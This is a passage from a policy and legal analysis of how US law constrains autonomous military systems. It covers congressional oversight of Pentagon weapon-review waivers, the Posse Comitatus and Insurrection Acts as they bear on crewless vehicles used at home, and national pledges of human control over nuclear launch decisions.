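| Section 1061, defense act for 2026 | He must notify the committees of any waiver within 30 days | Law |
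| Senate committee's bill for 2027 | Puts the review process into statute, prohibits some uses of AI, and creates a central record of incidents | Proposal |
| House committee's bill for 2027 | Tells the department to update the directive, but leaves most of the content to it | Proposal |

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* fills some of the gaps in paragraph 4.2. Each waiver notice must give the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified, though the Secretary may put details in a classified annex. Congress also extended the annual reports to cover the lawyers' reviews of these weapons.

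Section 1061 applies to "any successor directive", so the Secretary cannot avoid it by giving the policy a new number. But if a new edition exempted more weapons from the senior review, he would have fewer waivers to report, and if it abolished the review, he would have none. Congress would learn of the new edition under section 251, but after that it would receive no notice about the individual weapons that the review used to cover.

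The Senate committee's proposal would do much more. It would require weapons to have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control and to keep records of how they selected their targets, according to the Arms Control Association. The text largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Senators Gillibrand, Kelly, Schiff and Slotkin introduced other bills at about the same time. The House version would require the department to write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions on force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Those guidelines would cover some of the planning software that lost its safeguards in June.

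Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine said in mid-November that the defense policy bill and the spending bill would "get resolved at the same time". This ties the rules on autonomous weapons to an argument about the size of the budget. If the bills expire in January, supporters of the Senate text will be in a better position to try again, because Reed is in line to chair the committee, according to Greenberg Traurig. They would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

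### Reporting a decision and limiting it

Section 1061 requires the executive to report a waiver to Congress but leaves the decision with the executive. Suppose the Deputy Secretary waives the review for the tank-hunting munition on 1 March and a brigade fires it on 4 March. The Secretary has until 31 March to tell Congress. The munition could hit a row of tractors and kill their drivers before Congress learns of the waiver, and everyone involved would still have complied with section 1061.

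Congress could have required faster notice of waivers. The section just before the notice requirement in title 10 of the US Code gives the Secretary 48 hours to report certain sensitive military operations, such as lethal raids outside declared war zones. It is hard to see why reporting a waiver, which needs one signature, should take thirty days.

A limit would make the 1 March decision unlawful unless it met certain conditions. Congress could forbid the department to field an autonomous weapon without the three approvals, or refuse money for any weapon that lacked them. Officials take spending bans seriously because knowingly spending money against the terms of an appropriation can be a crime. Congress could also require notice some days before a waiver took effect, to give the committees time to object.

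Reports are still useful because Congress cannot regulate weapons it doesn't know about, and because a Deputy Secretary may hesitate to sign a waiver if he has to explain it to Reed's committee a month later. But their usefulness depends on whether the committee cares and whether the important facts are reported in a form that its members may discuss in public.

Putting a rule into statute may also limit the executive less than its supporters hope. An amendment by Senator Kelly, which the Senate committee approved, would write Directive 3000.09 into law, but the directive has never required a human to approve each target. A Small Wars Journal article therefore overstates the amendment's effect when it says the amendment would "effectively override" Trump's order by blocking the removal of humans from decisions to kill.

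According to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the Senate text would also keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" as the test for lethal force by AI. If the department still decides what is appropriate, the people the statute is supposed to restrain will determine what its wording means.

### Flexibility or statute?

The best argument for leaving the rules to the executive is that the technology changes faster than Congress can act. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be out of date within six months. A statute might freeze definitions that already work badly. If Congress had enacted the 2012 directive word for word, the law would not have defined "specific target group", and the department would have needed new legislation to define it.

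Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, is fairly relaxed about updates to the directive because he expects the military to want reliable weapons. He has a point, since no commander wants a weapon that might hit his own troops. But this incentive doesn't prevent someone from deliberately misusing a reliable weapon, and a person who intended to do so might well want to drop the requirement for three approvals.

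The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that if Congress does nothing, contractors and officials will make the rules "with no clear law to follow". This is an exaggeration, because the law of war binds those officials whatever the directive contains. The group is right, though, that no statute requires a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills someone, or requires the senior review.

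Lawmakers have also come to trust the department less. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both defense bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after disputes over the war with Iran and the dismissal of senior officers. Such dismissals matter for the senior review because a president who can replace the Vice Chairman and the under secretaries can look for successors who will approve the weapon, and so may not need a waiver. A statute could not prevent this entirely, but the Senate would at least have to confirm the permanent replacements.

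A review required by law also depends on having enough staff to carry it out. The Senate bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that autonomous weapons work as expected, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Without changing the statute, an administration that disliked the review could leave weapons waiting for testers or press the few remaining testers to work faster.

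It seems best to divide the rules by how often they need to change. Definitions and test methods should stay in the directive, where the department can correct them quickly. Congress should require the review by law and specify which offices take part and what a waiver requires. A waiver could end automatically after 60 days unless the Deputy Secretary renewed it in writing, with notice to Congress within 48 hours each time. The port's defenders could still use their prototype on the first night, but someone would have to justify the waiver again to extend it.

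## What limits apply to autonomous military systems used inside the United States?

Inside the United States, the main limits on autonomous military systems come from statutes, which a Secretary of Defense cannot waive or rewrite. Congress wrote the most important ones in the nineteenth century. They restrict the use of troops against the population and do not mention machines, so lawyers have to work out how they apply to a vehicle with no soldier in it.

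### The Posse Comitatus Act

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to willfully use the armed forces as a posse comitatus "or otherwise to execute the laws", unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorizes it. A posse comitatus was a group of residents whom a sheriff could summon to help enforce the law. The Act originally covered only the Army but now includes the Air Force, Navy, Marine Corps and Space Force. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

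The Posse Comitatus Act does not bind civilian agencies. Neither the Act nor Defense Department Directive 3000.09 applied when the Department of Homeland Security flew Predator drones over protests in Los Angeles in June 2025.

Whether the Act covers the National Guard depends on who commands it. Guard soldiers normally work for their state's governor, and while they do, the Act does not cover them, even if the federal government pays for the mission. It covers them once the President calls them into federal service (federalization). A Guard drone crew that lawfully helps the police follow a suspect under the governor's orders could therefore break federal law by doing the same thing after being federalized.

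Courts worked out much of what "execute the laws" means after the 1973 siege at Wounded Knee, South Dakota, where the Army helped federal agents. One test distinguishes an active role, such as arresting, searching or pursuing people, from passive help, such as providing advice, equipment or aerial photographs. Another is whether the military exercised power that civilians had to obey. Section 275 of title 10 also requires the Secretary to issue regulations that bar service members from directly participating in searches, seizures, arrests and similar activities.

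Violations of the Posse Comitatus Act rarely have legal consequences. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018) lists a few consequences, such as the exclusion of evidence from a trial, but concludes that compliance ordinarily results from "military self-restraint". The Act therefore depends mainly on officers' reluctance to act as police, and replacing soldiers with machines would leave fewer people to exercise that restraint.

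### The Insurrection Act

The Insurrection Act, sections 251 to 255 of title 10, is the largest exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. It lets the President use the regular military and the federalized Guard to enforce the law in four situations.

| Section | What must be happening | Does the state have to ask? |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | An insurrection against a state's government | Yes |
| 252 | Obstruction or rebellion that makes it "impracticable" to enforce federal law through the courts | No |
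| 253(1) | Violence or a conspiracy that deprives a group of people of constitutional rights, which the state cannot or will not protect | No |
| 253(2) | Violence or a conspiracy that obstructs federal law | No |

Section 255 extends the Act to Guam and the US Virgin Islands.

President Eisenhower used the Act in 1957 in Little Rock, Arkansas, where Governor Orval Faubus had ordered the state's Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school. Eisenhower sent Army paratroopers and federalized the Guard, which later protected the same students. The Guard's soldiers changed sides because their commander in chief was now the president instead of the governor, which is how a force that answers to an office should behave.

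As of mid-October 2026, no president had invoked the Insurrection Act since George H. W. Bush did so during the Los Angeles riots of May 1992 (Mancini, 2026, *President Trump Not Ruling Out Invoking the Insurrection Act Around the Midterms*). Trump has threatened several times to invoke it.

Section 254 requires the President to issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to go home "within a limited time". It does not set a minimum period, so the President could presumably set a deadline of one hour. It also does not expressly require the troops to wait until the deadline has passed.

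The Insurrection Act's four triggers for domestic deployment are vague. Read literally, section 253(2) would cover three people who agreed to hide a fugitive from federal marshals. *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly* (Braver and Desai, 2026) argues that the drafting history shows substantial limits on the President's authority. Section 253 also lets the President act through the armed forces "or by any other means", so he could easily argue that it covers autonomous vehicles.

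It is unclear how closely a court would examine the President's finding that one of these situations exists. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court held that the President alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), a case about a governor who used troops to restrict oil production, it held that judges may ask whether military measures fell within a "range of honest judgment". Law professor Joshua Braver thinks courts should defer broadly to the President in only one of the four situations, according to EconoTimes' *Scholar Says Insurrection Act History Narrows Presidential Deference* (2026).

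Congress could settle this question by passing a single statute with enforceable limits and judicial review, as McCord (2026) proposes in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*.

### The deployments of 2025

In 2025 Trump relied on a different statute, section 12406 of title 10. It lets the President federalize the Guard in case of invasion or rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States". He used it to send about 4,000 California Guard soldiers to Los Angeles in June, over Governor Gavin Newsom's objection, and later to call up Guard troops for Portland and Chicago.

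The Chicago case, *Trump v. Illinois*, was the first to reach the Supreme Court, which issued an interim order on 23 December 2025. The majority reasoned that "regular forces" in section 12406 probably means the regular military, not civilian federal officers. On that reading, the President must be unable to execute the laws with the military, a condition that makes sense only where the military could legally execute them. Because the Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids that, the majority concluded that the President probably needs some other legal authority before he can use section 12406 in this way.

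The government relied on the President's inherent power to protect federal staff and buildings. But it had argued for decades that the Posse Comitatus Act permits such protection because it does not count as executing the laws. The Court reasoned that the government could hardly claim that it does count as executing the laws under section 12406, and left the block on the deployment in place.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, objected that Illinois had given up the argument about "regular forces" in the lower courts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but worried about a mob storming a courthouse before the regular military could arrive. He pointed out that the decision did not address the Insurrection Act or the President's claimed power to protect federal property with regular troops. He added that presidents might now use those troops more. Autonomous vehicles could make that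 more likely. If the Army kept some near large cities, a President would need the Guard less and so have less reason to deal with a governor.

On 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that the Los Angeles federalization had been unlawful too. The majority found nothing close to a violent, armed, organized and open uprising against the government as a whole, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the court should not have ruled, because the government wanted to drop its appeal (FOX LA, *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*). Newsom had already regained control of his troops on 31 December 2025, but the ruling binds later Ninth Circuit panels if a President attempts a similar federalization.

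The same three judges had let the deployment continue in June 2025, because they thought courts owed the President great deference. Another panel followed them in the Portland case and relied partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false. A court that defers to the President depends heavily on the facts his lawyers supply. Judges would probably find those facts even harder to check if they came from a military system that had classified a crowd as hostile.

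The most useful ruling for autonomous systems is a separate one about what the troops did in Los Angeles. On 2 September 2025, Judge Charles Breyer held that they had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by setting up perimeters and traffic blockades and controlling crowds. The Ninth Circuit soon suspended his order, and its January order in *Newsom v. Trump* (2026) put the appeal on hold until it had decided the related California and Oregon cases. His reasoning is therefore informative but not settled law.

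### When a machine tracks or blocks people

Applied to machines that the regular military operates without the Insurrection Act or another exception, these rules probably give the following answers.

| What the machine does | Does it execute the law? |
|---|---|
| Films a district to map damage after a riot | Probably not, since aerial photography is passive help |
| Follows one suspect for the police | Probably, since pursuit is an active role |
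| Blocks a street so that nobody can pass | Yes on Breyer's reasoning |
| Guards the door of a federal courthouse | The executive has long said no; the Supreme Court left the question open |
| Holds a person until the police arrive | Yes, because this is a seizure |

When software selects the person, an official might argue that no soldier took part in the seizure. Section 275 offers some support for this argument because it covers direct participation by "a member" of the armed forces, and software is not a member. The official could also call the arrangement a loan of equipment to the police, which Congress allows. That argument would be convincing if police officers actually controlled the vehicle, but not if an Army unit had set its targets and could change them.

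His argument is weaker under the Posse Comitatus Act. The Act makes it a crime to use "any part" of the Army to execute the laws, so it matters what the person who deployed the vehicle used it for. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court treated an unattended truck that police had parked across a highway as a means of seizing the fleeing driver who crashed into it. By the same logic, a colonel who orders vehicles to hold everyone on a list has seized each person they hold, even if he never learns which people they found.

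It could be harder to prove that a colonel acted willfully if he orders autonomous vehicles only to protect a courthouse, but their software treats anyone who walks past three times as a threat and detains them. The colonel did not intend the detentions, the operator did not choose whom to detain, and the programmers may have been writing for a base in Iraq. A prosecutor might find nobody to charge, but the people detained could still ask a judge to stop the practice, because a judge can do that without convicting anyone.

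### The Pentagon's rules for use at home

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has no separate rule for domestic use. It covers both lethal and non-lethal force, and it mentions domestic law only once, when it requires the lawyers who review a weapon to check it against "all applicable domestic and international law". It requires commanders and operators to follow the rules of engagement, but troops helping civilian authorities at home normally follow the standing rules for the use of force instead, which the directive does not mention.

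Some of the directive's general provisions would still apply. An autonomous vehicle that fired pepper balls at people it had selected would need the senior review, because the exemption for non-lethal weapons covers only materiel targets. A weapon approved for desert warfare might need a new review before it patrolled American streets, because its environment and targets would differ substantially. The directive would not cover an unarmed vehicle that only watched people or blocked their way.

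Drones have a domestic policy of their own, the Department of Defense's *Guidance for the Domestic Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018). It covers drones that the department buys or that its personnel fly, including those of the National Guard under a governor's command. The required approval depends on the mission:

- Unit commanders approve training flights in airspace set aside for the military.
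- The commanders of regional combatant commands approve search and rescue, as well as the use of smaller drones to assess disasters.
- Governors approve the use of smaller drones by their own Guard, but only for search and rescue or to assess an incident.
- The Secretary of Defense approves all support to civilian police, and he cannot delegate this.
- He also approves any use that the policy does not list.

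Even with a governor's approval, the Guard may not point intelligence sensors at particular Americans without their consent. The policy gives monitoring protesters as an example of an inappropriate use. The entry on federal support to police does not include this language, so any such limit there depends on privacy law and the Secretary's judgment.

The policy mentions armed drones only in connection with training. The Secretary must approve exercises that use them outside restricted airspace. The policy does not ban armed drones in actual domestic operations, but because it does not list such use, that too would need the Secretary's approval. The under secretary for policy would make recommendations after consulting the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the department's top lawyer and others, and the Secretary could reject them. Officials must normally ask 30 days ahead, but the Secretary can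 approve urgent requests orally to protect life or property.

It is uncertain whether the 2018 policy is still in force. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists described it as in effect. In mid-2026 a commercial catalog still listed the Navy's instruction for carrying out the policy as active, but this is weak evidence. In July 2025 Hegseth rescinded policies that had restricted the production of drones and troops' access to them, but those changes mainly concerned supply. A Secretary could replace the 2018 policy with a new memorandum. The policy covers only aircraft, so it would not restrict ground robots.

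### Shooting down drones at home

Congress has given the military a narrow power to use force against other people's drones inside the United States. Section 130i of title 10 lets the Secretary of Defense authorize service members and civilian security staff to protect certain military sites. They may track a threatening drone, warn its operator, jam it, take over its controls or destroy it with reasonable force. The military needed an express power because shooting down an aircraft is normally a federal crime, and intercepting its radio signals can be one too.

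Section 130i gives people the power to use force against drones. If a system detected a drone over a missile base and fired by itself, somebody would have had to authorize that force in advance, so the responsible officer would have to decide beforehand what counted as a threat. That decision is easier for a missile base at night than for a base beside a suburb, where the system might detect a teenager's toy drone and the wreckage might land on a school.

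Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 speeds up approvals and legal reviews but does not change the rules on operational use, according to ExecutiveGov. A base commander may therefore get a weapon sooner without gaining any new right to fire it. New guidance in January had already given commanders of bases in the United States more power to detect and respond to drones.

The memorandum also requires the officials who approve these weapons to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Under a corrected copy of 5 November, completed legal reviews go to the department's General Counsel through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).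 The task force's job is to remove delays, so its lawyer may feel some pressure to forward reviews quickly, although the General Counsel still receives them.

### Forty vehicles around a courthouse

Suppose rioters have attacked a federal courthouse for three nights, and the governor refuses to ask for troops. The President invokes section 253. The Army surrounds twelve city blocks with forty crewless vehicles that carry cameras and pepper-ball launchers. Their software uses facial recognition to let residents through, turn other people back, and block the path of anyone on a list of suspects until federal marshals arrive. If somebody tries to push past, the vehicle can fire without an operator's approval.

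The Insurrection Act removes the Posse Comitatus Act as an obstacle, provided that the President has invoked it lawfully. People and courts could still stop the cordon at these points:

1. The three senior officials can refuse to approve the vehicles, unless the Deputy Secretary waives the review. If the Army removes the launchers, the vehicles need no review.
2. Military lawyers can find that the vehicles would violate the Constitution, for example because they use too much force.
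3. The Attorney General can advise the President that the facts do not satisfy section 253, but he can ignore her.
4. The President himself can decide against it, up to the moment he signs the proclamation to disperse. If he skips the proclamation, a judge has a simple reason to rule against him.
5. The Secretary and the commanders below him can question the order, and must refuse it if it is plainly unlawful.
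6. The staff officers who load the list of suspects can refuse to add, say, every journalist who covered the riots.
7. The operators can decline to activate the vehicles or can switch them off.
8. A federal judge can block the whole deployment or forbid particular uses of it.
9. A person whom the vehicles have trapped can ask a court for release, because invoking the Act does not suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention.
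10. Congress can cut off the money or change the law, though it would probably need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

A state governor cannot give orders to federal forces, and loses command of the state's National Guard if the President federalizes it. The governor can only sue, as Governor Gavin Newsom of California did.

Judges can act within days, but not on the first night. Trump called up the Illinois Guard on 4 October 2025, and a judge blocked the deployment five days later. In Los Angeles the first ruling also came within days, but the appeals court immediately suspended that ruling and found the federalization unlawful only sixteen months after it began. Until a judge acts, the cordon depends on the people at points 5 to 7.

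A traditional cordon of this size might need several hundred soldiers, while the vehicles might need only six operators in a trailer. Some soldiers might shoot out of panic, which the vehicles would not do. But some would let a woman through to fetch her insulin, and some would notice if the "suspects" were all local politicians. An operator watching seven screens is less likely to notice either the woman or the politicians.

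Fewer soldiers also make a court order harder to carry out. Suppose a judge rules one evening that the Army may protect the courthouse but may not hold people for the marshals. A captain could tell her soldiers within minutes, but the vehicles would keep trapping people until somebody with access deleted the list, and the officials in court might not know who had access. The judge could hold an official in contempt for defying the order, but this would not release anyone that night.

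Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the commander to name, before the deployment starts, an officer who can carry out a court's order within an hour. It could also make the vehicles' power to hold people expire every 24 hours unless that officer renews it. The vehicles could still guard the courthouse door after that power expires, so a late renewal would not let the rioters in.

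## What does a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons preserve when one person can order a launch?

A president needs less cooperation to launch a nuclear strike than to surround a courthouse with armed vehicles. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule a launch order, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the President does not have to consult anyone before giving it. Seven of the world's nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, have promised or endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons as they adopt AI. How much protection such a promise offers depends on what the people in the launch system can do.

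### From the President to the crews

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who testified to the Senate in 2017, distinguishes between the military waking the President and the President waking the military. Cold War planners designed the system for the first situation, in which sensors have detected incoming missiles. The President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders, who describe the attack and his options. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in about half that time. Some analysts estimate he would have less than ten minutes to decide.

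The US president can choose a prepared plan from the briefcase that a military aide carries near him. If there is time, he can ask US Strategic Command, the combatant command for nuclear forces, to prepare another. To give the order, he identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The Pentagon and Strategic Command then pass the order to the crews. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how the crews compare codes in the message with codes from their own safes. They do this to check that the order is authentic, and the procedure does not require them to judge whether it is wise.

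A president can lose the card. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff cut off his clothes and threw them away with the card inside, and the FBI later found it in a trash can. Bill Clinton's card was reportedly missing for months.

### A power without a statute

No act of Congress gives the President sole authority over nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service considers the power inherent in his constitutional role as commander in chief, while Knight-Boyle attributes it largely to policy tradition, with the Constitution as the usual legal support. Congress can take the power away by passing a law only if it rests on tradition rather than on the Constitution.

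The tradition began when Harry Truman sought more control over his generals. The Secretary of War and the Army chief of staff approved the 1945 directive to bomb Hiroshima, and Truman had no part in drafting it. He took control of further atomic attacks that August. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted a policy that the president would decide on using atomic weapons in a war "when he considers such decision to be required."

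*Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, by Dumbacher for the Council on Foreign Relations, also describes sole authority as Truman's way of limiting his generals. It still works well for that purpose, because locks on the weapons and rules requiring several people to act together make it very unlikely that an officer could launch one without the President. But these measures do not protect against a bad decision by the President.

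### Who could refuse?

The duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order also applies to orders to use nuclear weapons. To be lawful, an attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so an order to use them first is not unlawful for that reason alone.

Lawyers review the strike plans in advance, but they cannot know the circumstances in which a president will choose one. A strike on missile silos might be lawful during an attack and unlawful in peacetime. Someone has to judge whether the strike is lawful when the President orders it, and the launch crews are poorly placed to do so. They sit underground or at sea, and the message does not explain the President's reasons. They also presume, as soldiers generally do, that an order from the proper authority is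 legal.

The people most able to refuse are therefore the senior officers at the command center that receives the President's call, and the commander of Strategic Command. Robert Kehler, a retired general who held that post, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without an obvious crisis, the officers should start by asking him what was happening and bringing in his advisers, rather than by saying no. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

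Kehler thinks it implausible that these officers would simply carry out an illegal order, though he concedes it is theoretically possible. Greg Weaver, a former deputy director on the Joint Staff, worries more about a president who behaves erratically during a war, when there would be a plausible reason to discuss nuclear weapons and the legal argument would be easier to make. For example, Weaver considers a strike proportionate if it kills 7 million Russian civilians but saves 170 million Americans. The President would have to show that the strike would have that effect. But the officers who must accept his reasoning are not lawyers, and they might have only minutes to examine a prediction that nobody could verify.

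### Major Hering's question

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to join a missile crew. He asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The Air Force's position was that a launch officer did not need to know. It took him off the course, and a board of inquiry recommended his discharge. He left the service in 1975.

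The Air Force had a serious reason for its view, because an enemy might hope to destroy the missiles while crews investigated the President's state of mind. But Hering wanted to know whether somebody above him had checked, not to investigate the President's mind himself, and the launch procedure gave him no such assurance. Crews can use the codes to verify that an order came from the President, but a president who has lost his mind still has his code card. The Twenty-fifth Amendment offers a way to remove such a president from power, but this would be very unlikely to happen within ten minutes.

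Senior officials have reportedly tried, on their own initiative, to limit a president's power to order a launch alone. Knight-Boyle writes that in 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behavior, told the military to seek approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. But the story rests largely on what Schlesinger told people afterwards, and no written order has become public.

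After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if a launch order came. What he meant by this is disputed. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, who revealed the instruction in a book that September, presented it as a precaution against President Trump. In a memorandum to Congress the same month, Milley wrote that he belonged to the "chain of communication" but not to the chain of command. He explained that his role was to join the conference that authenticates an order and to make sure that the President was fully informed.

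If Milley only reminded the officers to include him, he was following normal procedure, but if he meant that they should wait for his consent, he was claiming a veto that federal law denies the Chairman. Schlesinger had a better claim to be consulted, since the Secretary is normally in the chain of command, but the President can bypass him. According to Knight-Boyle, officers would not have had to follow either man's instruction. She quotes the security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, who argue that relying on military disobedience "without clear legal backing" is unreliable and sets a bad constitutional example.

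### What the pledges promise

In 2021, a US commission on AI recommended that the nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and they made most of their pledges after that. France, the United Kingdom and the United States, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), promised human involvement in preparing a decision and in carrying it out. The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) used similar wording but promised a human "in the loop", a phrase the department's directive on autonomous weapons avoids. Congress added a statement of policy in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defense act.

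| Text | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| British defense AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Control in general |
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Preparing the decision and carrying it out |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to" preparing and carrying out the President's decisions | Preparing the decision and carrying it out |
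| Draft Political Declaration, February 2023 | Almost the same as the joint paper | Preparing the decision and carrying it out |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision itself |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the decision |

The February 2023 draft of the Political Declaration, a US-led statement on military AI, included a sentence that would have extended the three governments' promise to every state that endorsed the declaration. The State Department left that sentence out of the November version, and the text does not explain why. The omission removed a simple way for other nuclear powers to accept the same standard, though it did not cancel the earlier promise, and most of the states that later endorsed the declaration have no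 nuclear weapons. Pakistan and the three original governments later endorsed the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which includes the sentence in almost the same words.

Biden and Xi's agreement was the first between the American and Chinese leaders on this subject, and the narrowest of these promises. It would allow software to detect an attack, recommend a response and fire the missiles, as long as a person decided whether to launch them.

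Section 1638 covers almost the opposite part of the process. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, describes it as keeping final authorization under human control. The text assumes that the President makes the decision, and it protects the human actions that follow. It also warns against letting AI compromise the "validation of communications from command authorities", which comes closer than any of the other pledges to addressing an order from the wrong person. But the section is weakly worded. It says that AI "should not compromise" these principles, sets no penalty and does not specify who must do what.

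None of these sentences specifies how many people must take part or requires any of them to check that a launch would be lawful. The joint paper says elsewhere that states should consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defense and in accordance with the UN Charter, but it does not link this condition to the commitment to keep a human involved.

Several of the pledges also do not specify which human must be in control. If a general seized the codes in a coup and ordered a launch, a human would still control the decision, as the wording that Biden and Xi agreed on requires. The British strategy is more specific because it uses the word "political", and the American texts refer to the President. Even these would allow a system in which one elected leader was the only person who could stop a launch.

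### Since 2025

The United States repeated its pledge in its national report for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. As quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the report promises a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". The 2022 version covered "all actions critical to" those tasks. The shorter wording may just be a summary, but read literally it would require a human somewhere in each task rather than at every critical step.

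Other governments have made statements of their own:

- China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and control all relevant weapons "to prevent unauthorized actions".
- India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would stay under human control.
- Russia's report for the 2026 conference gave human judgment a "decisive role", with strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders.

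These governments were less willing to accept a common rule. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear weapons state opposed it or abstained.

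The votes do not show that these governments have abandoned human control. The resolution covered entire communications systems, more than most of the pledges do, and presented the demand as a temporary measure until countries eliminate their nuclear weapons. The US delegation's objection that a UN resolution could lead to centralized global control of AI concerned a separate text on military AI in general, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

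The treaty conference ended on 22 May 2026 without agreement on a final document (Foley, in *Tragedy and Potential*). Two weeks later, NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden framework, including its ban on taking humans out of the loop in nuclear decisions. Section 1638 remains law, but it does not directly prohibit this as the framework did.

In July the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. They would first have to agree on what it covers. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that states have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight. Defining them would be a large task in the United States alone, where about 250 systems support the President's decision, by some estimates in a 2025 Congressional Research Service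 primer.

### If software replaced the crews

If the Air Force replaced its missile crews with software that checked the codes and launched the missiles, the President would still decide whether to launch, and officers at the command centers would still receive his call. The change would remove only a small part of the protection against a bad order.

Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and any two crews can launch them by turning their keys. This example assumes, like the earlier one of an illegal order, that each person independently has a one-in-ten chance of refusing, and that either officer can stop a crew from turning its keys. Each crew then has an 81 percent chance of acting (0.9 squared), and the chance that at least two of the five act is more than 99 percent. If all ten officers had to agree, the chance of a launch would be about 35 percent. Under the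 two-crew rule, each officer would need a 44 percent chance of refusing for the launch to be as likely to fail as to succeed.

The rule makes sense for deterrence because an enemy could destroy three command posts without stopping the squadron from launching. But it also means that a few crew members who refused could not stop a launch the president had ordered. Refusal would matter more on a submarine, where a launch reportedly needs four people. Crews everywhere could still refuse in large numbers if, for example, they had heard that the cabinet had just declared the President unfit, whereas software that checked only codes would launch anyway.

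Replacing the officers who receive the President's call with software would remove much more. These officers can ask him why he wants to launch, find his advisers and delay the order while people argue. Whatever Schlesinger and Milley intended, their instructions also depended on officers who could make a phone call. The Biden–Xi agreement would allow software to take over all of this work. The 2022 US pledges would require a human for each critical action, but it is uncertain whether that human must be able to question the President or need only confirm that the software is working.

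AI may also affect what the President believes is happening. Dumbacher, who worked on the Biden–Xi commitment in government, says most current upgrades to US nuclear systems replace analog equipment with digital and do not add machine learning. She expects the upgrades that do add it to be in planning, intelligence and early warning, and considers false information the main danger from AI. Congress expressly welcomed AI in early warning networks in section 1638.

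In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported it as a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. He had no power to launch anything, but his judgment could keep a false alarm from reaching leaders as a confirmed attack. A president who received only a machine's assessment would still have full control over the launch decision, but might have no good reason to doubt the assessment.

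### Sole authority and the bills to limit it

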